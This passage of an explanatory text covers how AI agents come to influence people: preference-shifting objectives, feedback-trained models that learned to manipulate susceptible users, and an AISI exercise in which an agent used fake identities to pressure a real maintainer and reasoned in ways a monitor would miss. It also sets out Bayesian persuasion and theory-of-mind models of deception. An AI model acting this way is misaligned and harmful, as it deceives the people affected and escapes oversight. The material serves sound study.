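Another reply is to give up on indifference and build the person's interests into the goal. Carroll and colleagues show why this is difficult when the agent can change what the person values. The usual model of a learning agent has one fixed reward function, which scores every step. Their model adds the person's "cognitive state", meaning any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges events. This state can change by itself or through the agent's actions, and the same event can be scored differently depending on the state.

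Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. His total is therefore zero after the second exposure and positive from the third, so a system that maximises the sum of his scores at each moment converts him.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial values removes the system's reason to change them, but it also gives the system a reason to keep them from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his values, it has a reason to keep him one and to pull him back if he drifts away.

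Making the system look less far ahead doesn't always help either. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But one that looks only a single step ahead will serve clickbait because it doesn't account for the user's later loss of trust, and looking further ahead removes that incentive.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose values score what happens | Main problem |
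|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock people in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot help people improve on how they would have developed; can still reward influence |
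| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick; can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All the values the person could come to have; none may do worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

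Initial reward has another problem besides locking people into their initial values. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial values makes him a poet, which changes his values, and then keeps him a poet even though he is unhappy. The same example is also an objection to natural shifts, the category in which Carroll and colleagues place Farquhar and colleagues' method.

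Using small constructed examples, Carroll and colleagues show that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too averse to risk to be practical. They conclude that a straightforward solution "may not exist". Someone could still propose a ninth objective that does better, so the result does not prove that no objective can work, although people sometimes summarise it that way.

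Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly what the person values and how those values change, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a case with piano lessons, which Bob dreads now but would come to love, in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to go ahead with the piano lessons, but no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases.

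### Training on what users like

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues class this as close to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. People may prefer an answer because it is better, but also because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer through the reader's beliefs to the rating. This path shows that the incentive is possible, but only experiments can show whether models learn to act on it.

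Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when that earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A test that averages over users could easily miss this. Further safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

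The users were simulated, and the researchers made some of them reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that feedback training can produce targeting, but not how often commercial training does. Some evidence about flattery, a milder problem, comes from a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. That year, *Machine Bullshit* reported that training on human feedback made language models markedly more indifferent to the truth.

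### Pressure on a real software maintainer

An agent can also turn to influence when its task doesn't involve pleasing or persuading anyone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to the company's own model, Mythos 5, out of 43 runs.

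In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions of such models. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents did similar things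 in runs where they had everything they needed.

The case shows a limit of incentive analysis. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, so getting the code accepted would presumably not have brought the agent any closer to the data. A correct diagram would therefore have no path from the agent's messages through the maintainer's consent to the agent's goal. The agent acted as if there were such a path because it mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Everitt and colleagues' theorem concerns policies that are optimal for the diagram as drawn, so a designer could have drawn the correct diagram, found no incentive, and still have failed to predict what the agent did.

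Mythos 5 may have been mistaken about who was real. Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation, where its actions could not affect anyone. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm real people and whether the exercise allowed one.

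After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it still went on to attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

These results are evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 simply made a mistake. A sales agent with some concern for the customer changes its pitch once it learns of the hidden defect. Telling Mythos 5 about the maintainer changed its answers, but not its actions. An explicit prohibition usually stopped it.

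Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion that suited its task instead of weighing the evidence. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They also suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without detailed information about the training.

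Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays, but that may be partly because it suspected a test more often.

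The same suspicion makes the whole experiment harder to interpret. A model that treats the maintainer in a replay as fictional is correct, so its attack there is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take these attacks seriously, because in July the model called a real target simulated. Such reasoning can also mislead developers' monitoring systems. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, the offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

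## How much can an agent gain from a listener who reasons correctly?

An agent can profit from influencing a listener even if the listener knows what the agent wants, knows how it chooses its messages and draws only correct conclusions from them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out when this is possible and how much the agent can gain. They call the agent the sender and the listener the receiver. In their model, the sender can only decide what the receiver gets to find out. It cannot pay or threaten the receiver, or misreport what it finds.

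### A rule fixed in advance

The model starts with a state of the world, ω, which neither side knows yet. Both sides give each possible state the same probability, μ₀(ω), called the prior. The sender then chooses a signalling scheme, a rule fixed in advance that gives the probability π(*s* | ω) of each message *s* in each state ω. The receiver sees the scheme, then sees the message, and updates by Bayes' rule:

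μ(ω | *s*) = π(*s* | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(*s* | ω′) μ₀(ω′).

The numerator is the probability that the state is ω and the message is *s*, and the denominator is the total probability of the message *s*. The receiver then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the new belief. In the model, the receiver breaks ties by taking the action the sender prefers.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome. Choosing an investigation therefore amounts to choosing a signalling scheme.

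With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always reports guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also reports guilt for 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Report of guilt | Report of innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 reports of guilt are correct, so after each one the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability exactly 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts all 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

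To see why 3/7 is the best rate, let *q* be the share of innocent defendants who get a report of guilt. After such a report, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*). This is at least 0.5 only if *q* is at most 3/7. A prosecutor who sets *q* at 1/2 leaves the judge's belief at 0.46 and wins no convictions.

### Why the average belief cannot move

A report of guilt raises the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, and a report of innocence lowers it to 0. The average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. Every scheme satisfies it, and they prove that it is the only restriction, so for any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, some scheme produces it.

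This shows that the prosecutor cannot do better than 60%. If more than 60% of cases left the judge with a belief of 0.5 or above, the average belief would be higher than 0.3.

The same reasoning gives a general method. Let *v*(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ. For the prosecutor, *v* is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If a scheme produces two beliefs, the sender's average payoff is the height above the prior of the straight line joining the two matching points on the graph of *v*. The highest payoff the sender can reach this way is the value at the prior of the concave closure of *v*, written V. This is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *v*, and it looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph.

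The prosecutor's string rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. So V(μ) = 2μ for beliefs up to 0.5, and V(0.3) = 0.6. A sender gains from persuasion exactly when V is above *v* at the prior.

If *v* is a straight line, V is the same line and no scheme helps. Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows a consequence of this. A politician sets a policy at her best estimate of the ideal level. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of that ideal level and some fixed, more extreme level. The lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything if the ideal level has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. This choice doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed level is, because no study can raise the politician's estimate on average.

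### What the judge is guaranteed

Because the judge knows the scheme and can ignore the report, the judge is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as with no information. The prosecutor's scheme gives the judge exactly that minimum. The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly (30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants), the same number as by acquitting everyone. The scheme therefore harms the judge only in comparison with full information, which would let the judge decide all 100 cases correctly.

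The guarantee applies only to the judge, and only by the judge's own scoring, which counts freeing a guilty person and imprisoning an innocent one as equally bad. The defendants would not count them equally. Without an investigation, the 30 mistakes are guilty people who go free, while with the prosecutor's investigation they are innocent people who go to prison.

The prosecutor needs to know a lot about the judge to gain this much. Suppose the judge is equally likely to require a 0.5 or a 0.6 probability of guilt before convicting, and the prosecutor cannot tell which. The original scheme now wins 60% of cases against the first kind of judge and none against the second. A more careful scheme, which brings the judge's belief to 0.6, wins 50% against both, so the prosecutor prefers it. The agent's ignorance about its target helps the target here, because a judge who would have convicted at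 0.5 is now right 80% of the time.

The judge could also refuse to convict when the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. The judge loses nothing by acquitting at that point, but the prosecutor loses the case. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Bargaining* that being able to ignore the sender gives a receiver bargaining power when the two meet repeatedly. If the judge could credibly insist on a probability of at least 0.75, the prosecutor would win only 40% of cases, and the judge would be right 90% of the time. In a single trial the threat is weak, because a judge who thinks the probability of guilt is 0.6 would rather convict.

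### Judges who reason differently

The guarantee holds only if the receiver knows the scheme, starts from an accurate prior and updates correctly. In the table, one of these conditions changes at a time, and the prosecutor chooses their own best scheme for each judge.

| The judge | Convicts | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 60% | 70% |
| Takes every report of guilt at face value | 100% | 30% |
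| Thinks that 40% of defendants are guilty | 77% | 53% |
| Overreacts to reports | 76% | 54% |
| Underreacts to reports | 55% | 75% |

If the judge takes reports at face value, the prosecutor reports guilt every time. The judge is then right only about the 30% who are guilty, and would have done far better by ignoring the reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

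The judge with the wrong prior reasons correctly and knows exactly how the prosecutor's scheme works. But a judge who starts with a 0.4 probability of guilt will convict whenever the prosecutor reports guilt, even if the prosecutor does so for two thirds of innocent defendants. That judge expects to be right 60% of the time, the same rate they would expect from acquitting everyone, but is actually right 53% of the time.

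The formulas in the last two rows come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which takes them from economics and cognitive science. The overreacting judge counts each report as if it were two independent ones. The underreacting judge moves only four fifths of the way from the prior to the correct belief, and so reaches only 0.46 after a report that should lead to 0.5. Because the prosecutor has to allow for this bias by offering better evidence, the underreacting judge ends up right more often than one who reasons perfectly.

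### When nothing binds the sender

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate also depends on commitment. Lin and colleagues divide commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a scheme beforehand, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it.

Without commitment, the sender has only cheap talk, meaning messages that can be sent without penalty and that nobody can check. Suppose the prosecutor privately knows the truth and can say anything. If a statement led to a conviction, the prosecutor would make it about every defendant, so it would carry no information. The judge would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and would convict nobody. The conviction rate therefore falls from 60% to zero, while the judge is still right 70% of the time. The prosecutor would gladly promise to admit that 40 of the 70 innocent defendants are innocent, but has no way to make the promise believable.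 Cheap talk can still convey some information when the two sides want similar things.

The result is different when the receiver can check the facts that the sender presents. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, the sender must tell the truth but may leave things out. A prosecutor who had proof of guilt would show it, so a sceptical judge treats silence as a sign of innocence. The judge therefore convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and acquits the rest.

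The argument also works with more than two possibilities. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 9, 6 or 1 to a buyer, and the seller can prove its value. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average, about 5.3. The seller of a product worth 9 would therefore show proof, and the buyer would then expect a silent seller's product to be worth 3.5 on average. Since 6 is more than 3.5, the seller of a product worth 6 would show proof too. Only the seller of a product worth 1 would have no reason to show proof, so the buyer could infer that a silent seller's product is worth 1.

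This chain breaks if some sellers have no proof to show. If half of them lack it, whatever their product is worth, a silent seller might have a good product, and the buyer should expect a silent seller's product to be worth 4.25 on average. A seller whose product is worth 1 can then stay silent and pass for one who has no proof. Similarly, a customer who hears nothing about plan B from a sales agent can't tell whether the agent is hiding the plan's value or doesn't know it. The chain also requires buyers to be suspicious enough of silence, and in Jin and colleagues' experiment many were not.

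A prosecutor who is allowed to hide results can still get back to a 60% conviction rate, provided that the judge can check whatever the prosecutor does show. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for a sender who publicly chooses how much to learn. The judge knows which test the prosecutor ordered and treats a missing result as unfavorable to the prosecutor. The prosecutor gains by openly choosing a test that cannot tell all the innocent from the guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than commitment does, so 60% is the most any prosecutor can get from this judge.

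Commitment has several sources in practice. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies must register a trial's design before they collect data. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) adds the example of a school that has a public grading policy and can improve its students' job prospects by giving only coarse grades.

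A chatbot partly fits the assumption. Training sets its rule for responding before a customer arrives, so it is less free than the prosecutor to change the rule when lying would help it. But nobody tells the customer the rule, and the chatbot's developer may not be able to state it.

### Language models in the sender's role

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play three textbook cases in ordinary language: the courtroom, a professor writing recommendation letters for students, and police patrols and speeding drivers. In the professor's case, a third of the students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. The professor's best scheme is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones, so that the employer hires two thirds of all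 the students.

In these games, each side's strategy is a prompt, which might set the tone of a letter or how much detail it gives. A program finds a stable mix of the prompts so far, then has a language model write a better prompt for each side. It adds these to the pool and repeats the process. To imitate commitment, the program copies the parts of the sender's prompt that shape the sender's messages into the receiver's prompt.

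In the version closest to the textbook, which reduces each letter to a yes or no, after ten rounds either side could gain only about 0.1 by changing its strategy. Free text gave slightly worse results. When the same receiver played several times and remembered what had happened, the sender learned first that lying helped it, then that lying too much made the receiver retaliate, and it settled on lying fairly rarely.

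Two details make it less certain that the models were doing what the theory describes. Li and colleagues replaced the courtroom investigation with a prosecutor who selects from existing evidence, which is closer to selective disclosure than to a test with a binding result. They also found that removing the commitment step had little effect on how often the sender lied, although in theory it should matter a great deal. They suggest that a sender who plays repeatedly has a reputation to protect, which would replace the missing commitment. Alternatively, the receiver may have made little use of the scheme in its prompt.

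In a real conversation, nobody writes the sender's scheme into the listener's prompt, so He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, had the persuader announce it. A car seller, for example, tells the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller would lie about a bad car. When the persuader had the full details of the scenario and spelled out the calculation, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 98% of cases, compared with 58% for a simple appeal. But the announcement is itself cheap talk, because nothing holds the seller to the 80%, and a listener who reasoned correctly would ask why the seller had chosen that number. The high success rate suggests that the listeners trusted the number.

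Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, moved further from the textbook, to debates on controversial claims. One model argues for a claim and another gives its stance on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuasion gain is the change in that score. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, the average gains over 475 cases were:

| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
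|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Cheng and You's second measure is how much each message reveals about the true state, given what came before. They approximated it by how similar a sender's messages were to one another, and found that larger models varied their messages more as the conversation went on. The approximation is loose because a sender can vary its messages without revealing anything.

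They also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with persuasion gain as the reward. Over three rounds, its gain against the receiver it trained with rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the larger Llama model's 0.42 but well below GPT-4o's gain. Its gain also rose against receivers it had not trained with, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B.

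Bayes plausibility can be used to check whether a receiver who reasons correctly could have produced these gains. If the seven stances represent evenly spaced beliefs, a sender can gain at most one point on average from such a receiver, and only by exploiting the rounding of beliefs to stances. DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 1.27 points over three rounds. So either the stances are not evenly spaced, the receiver started with mistaken expectations about the evidence, or it did not account for the fact that the sender would argue for the claim regardless.

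### Is a language model a fair stand-in for a Bayesian listener?

Cheng and You used language models as receivers because earlier research had found that they approximate Bayesian inference. To check this choice, they asked 45 people to judge the receiver's updates in 149 transcripts. The participants found the direction of the update reasonable 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. The receiver is therefore plausible to human readers, but they might make the same mistakes it does.

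The differences between receivers are harder to reconcile with a single ideal listener. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Over three rounds, even the untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. Some of this may reflect different starting opinions, but a persuasion score depends at least as much on the receiver as on the persuader. Cheng and You acknowledge that their receivers are not perfectly Bayesian.

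Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested the updating more directly. They broke up trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence and had language models act as the court. Some models saw the evidence that favoured the prosecution first, and others saw it last. The order should make no difference to a Bayesian's final verdict, and the models met this standard only in part. Where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers could calculate the correct belief. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with it, and small models' beliefs correlated less. The calculation relied on another model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, though human raters largely agreed with them.

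*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow the rule that updated beliefs should average to the prior. If a model reasons correctly, nobody should be able to predict from its first opinion which way it will change its mind. The score is the slope of a line that uses the first opinion to predict the change, so it should be zero. It was widely positive in forecasts, moral arguments and reviews of academic papers, so models that leaned towards a view at the start tended to lean further after thinking about it. In forecasting, where the researchers could check the answers, a higher score went with lower accuracy. Much of this reasoning happened without anyone trying to persuade the model, so the result is stronger evidence about how models update in general than about how they respond to a sender with a motive.

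A persuader can exploit these departures. Cheng, Shen and colleagues trained some small models to persuade only Bayesian listeners and others to persuade a mixture of listeners with different biases. The models trained on the mixture shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, and they kept an advantage when the listener was GPT-5-mini with no instruction to be biased in any particular way.

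## What happens when one agent models the other more deeply?

The judge in the courtroom example knew the prosecutor's scheme and took it into account. A target often knows far less, while the influencing agent may know a good deal about how the target thinks. An agent that can simulate the target's reasoning can choose actions based on the beliefs they will produce, and the target may have no way to tell.

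### A deceiver that simulates its target

Early programs of this kind stored their beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit statements and reasoned from them by logical rules. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, used this design to build a deceiver called Donald and a target called Ivan. Some of Donald's beliefs are about Ivan's beliefs. They define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver believes is false, in order to reach a further goal. They also require the deceiver to have a model of the target's mind, so a chatbot that found a misleading sentence by trial and error would not count.

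Suppose Donald is selling a car. Ivan believes a car with only one previous owner is reliable, and asks whether this car had only one. Donald believes the car had several owners and is unreliable, but wants Ivan to think it is reliable. Donald tries each answer on its model of Ivan. The simulated Ivan concludes that the car is reliable if the answer is yes, but has no reason to think so if the answer is no.

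The lie would get Donald what it wants, so Donald next estimates how likely the lie is to work. It multiplies Ivan's trust in Donald, Donald's skill at reading that trust, and Donald's confidence in its model of Ivan. In Sarkadi and colleagues' example, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. A reckless Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. The three numbers are assumptions, and the model includes no method for Donald to measure them.

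A cautious Donald therefore tells the truth, but Ivan is sceptical. When its trust is below 0.75, Ivan takes the answer for a lie and believes the opposite. It decides that the car had one owner and must be reliable, which is what Donald wanted it to think. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception, although their definition of deception requires intent. The result also depends on Ivan's crude rule of believing the opposite of any answer it distrusts. If Donald's answers are true 40% of the time and Ivan had no opinion beforehand, Ivan should think the opposite only 60% likely.

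Donald could have exploited Ivan's scepticism by deliberately telling the truth. To plan that, Donald would need to represent what Ivan thinks about Donald's honesty, which requires one more layer than this model has. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Sarkadi notes that his models cover what the two agents tell each other, but not how a deceiver might mislead a target by changing the environment.

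### From one mind to two

A more general model can handle both extra layers and changes to the environment. It starts with a single agent in a world it cannot fully see, which researchers call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, which moves the world to a new state *s′* with probability T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and then makes an observation *o* with probability O(*o* | *s′*, *a*). Each action also brings a reward that depends on the state. Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief *b*, a probability for each state, and updates it after every step:

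*b′*(*s′*) ∝ O(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

The sum runs over the old states, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize worth 10 points is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen, and it hears a growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door otherwise. After one growl from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door would earn an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so it is better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is now worth about 6.7 points.

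A second agent at the doors can also open one, which moves the tiger to a random place. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the other agent's actions as noise, for example by assuming that each door opens by itself 10% of the time. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) instead puts a model of the other agent into the state. In its interactive POMDP, the agent holds beliefs about pairs (*s*, *m*), where *s* is the physical state and *m* is a possible model of the other agent. The model can be a simple rule of behaviour, or it can include beliefs, preferences and rational choice. Those beliefs may be about the first agent.

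Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can directly observe or change the other's beliefs or preferences. An agent can influence another's beliefs only by changing something the other will observe, as Iago did with the handkerchief. They remark that this excludes direct "mind control".

The belief update now has more parts:

*b′*(*s′*, *m′*) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × P(*c* | *m*) × T(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *c*) × P(*m′* | *m*, *s′*, *a*, *c*) × O(*o* | *s′*, *a*, *c*).

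Here *c* is the other agent's action, and the sum runs over the old states, the old models and *c*. After the prior belief, the terms from left to right give the agent's predictions of what the other agent did, how the two actions changed the world, and how the other agent's mind changed because of what it saw. Finally, the agent weights each possibility by how well it fits the agent's own observation.

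Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi apply this to the tiger. Suppose the first agent knows that the second has no idea where the tiger is, and so predicts that it will listen. Both listen, and the first hears a growl from the left and no creaking doors. Its new beliefs are:

| | The other agent leans left | The other agent leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

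The first agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only 74.5% sure that the other agent thinks so too. It can estimate the other's belief without observing it because it knows how the other agent listens and revises its view.

### How deep the nesting goes

Agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs could nest forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a chosen depth. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) call this the depth of mentalising and count it from −1. An agent at depth −1 has a goal but treats everyone else as part of the environment. An agent at depth 0 models others as depth −1 agents, and an agent at depth 1 models them as depth 0 agents.

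*Mindgames* (Dayan, 2023), a lecture on this research, illustrates the depths of modeling with a shop. A buyer walks to an apple or an orange and takes it for free while the seller watches. The seller then sets prices for a second round.

| Depth | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Takes the fruit that is worth more after subtracting the walk |
| 0 | Seller | Infers the buyer's taste from the walk and charges more for the favourite |
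| 1 | Buyer | Takes a fruit that is very close, even when it prefers the other, to hide its taste |
| 2 | Seller | Infers nothing from the choice of a very close fruit |

Further layers changed the two sides' behaviour very little. In this example, the customer uses the extra depth to protect itself from the seller, but a seller could use the same depth to exploit a customer.

### Why changing a belief pays

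The reward in an interactive POMDP usually depends only on the physical world, so nothing in it tells the agent to care what anyone believes. Alon and colleagues show how an interest in the target's beliefs arises anyway. They divide the effect of an action on the agent's total reward into an immediate part and a gradual part that comes through the target's later behaviour. The gradual part depends on a product:

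∂(target's next action) / ∂(agent's policy) = ∂(action) / ∂(target's policy) × ∂(target's policy) / ∂(target's belief) × ∂(target's belief) / ∂(agent's policy).

The agent's action changes what the target believes, which changes the target's policy and therefore what the target does. The target's behavior then changes the agent's later reward. If any of these effects is zero, the agent can't influence its reward this way. For example, the target may ignore the evidence, or it may act the same way whatever it believes.

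In a causal influence diagram, the same chain is a path from the agent's decision through the target's belief to the agent's utility. With a nested model, the agent can calculate how much a particular change in that belief would affect its utility and which action would produce the change.

Modeling another agent more deeply can benefit that agent if the two share a goal. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) had ten people play a version of Twenty Questions in which a program guesses a word from yes-or-no answers. One program treated the answers as fixed facts about the word. The other modeled players as choosing their answers to steer its next question, and it did noticeably better. The players were helping the program find the word, so misleading them would not have served its goal.

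### Passing for a random sender

Alon and colleagues study deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver some of 1 unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

There are three types of sender at depth −1. One makes every offer from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The other two gain from a deal only if they keep more than a threshold share, ψ, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. Their utility from an accepted offer *x* is 1 − *x* − ψ. They usually start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver refuses.

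The depth-0 receiver works out which type of sender it faces. It refuses low offers from a threshold sender to push the next ones up. Refusing a random sender's offer achieves nothing, because the next offer doesn't depend on what the receiver did, so the receiver's best policy is to accept everything. A threshold sender therefore benefits if the receiver believes the sender is random.

One belief update shows how easily this works. Suppose the receiver initially gives each type a probability of 1/3. The random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, or 0.091. Threshold senders choose offers with probability proportional to exp(utility / τ), where τ sets how random their choices are. With τ at 0.1, the value Alon and colleagues give for the receiver, raising an opening offer by 0.1 makes it about 2.7 times less likely. Threshold senders open with 0 in 63% of games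 and with 0.5 in only 0.4%. These figures are the same for both thresholds because ψ lowers the utility of every offer equally.

Bayes' rule then gives the receiver's new beliefs:

| Type of sender | Before | After an opening offer of 0 | After an opening offer of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.914 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.466 | 0.043 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.466 | 0.043 |

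A single generous offer raises the probability of a random sender from 33% to 91%.

A threshold sender at depth 1 can run this calculation too. It opens with a fairly high offer and then cuts its offers sharply. The cuts don't reveal its type, because a random sender makes low offers as often as high ones. Alon and colleagues describe ordinary threshold senders as repeating an offer once the receiver has accepted it, so a cut after an accepted offer is even evidence that the sender is random. In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type more likely than the threshold types throughout the game.

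The sender gives up money in the opening offer and recovers it in later rounds. Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and 0.1 in the other 11 rounds, and the receiver accepts every time. The sender keeps 10.4 units and the receiver gets 1.6. A receiver who believes the offers are random expects each side to get 6, so the sender keeps 73% more than the receiver expected. In the simulations of Alon and colleagues, the sender kept on average 40% more with a threshold of 0.1 and 70% more with a threshold of 0.5.

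### Measuring false belief and regret

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if the agent knowingly uses it to give the target a false belief, the target acts in the agent's favour as a result, and the policy earns the agent at least as much as any other would. They measure the false belief and the resulting action separately.

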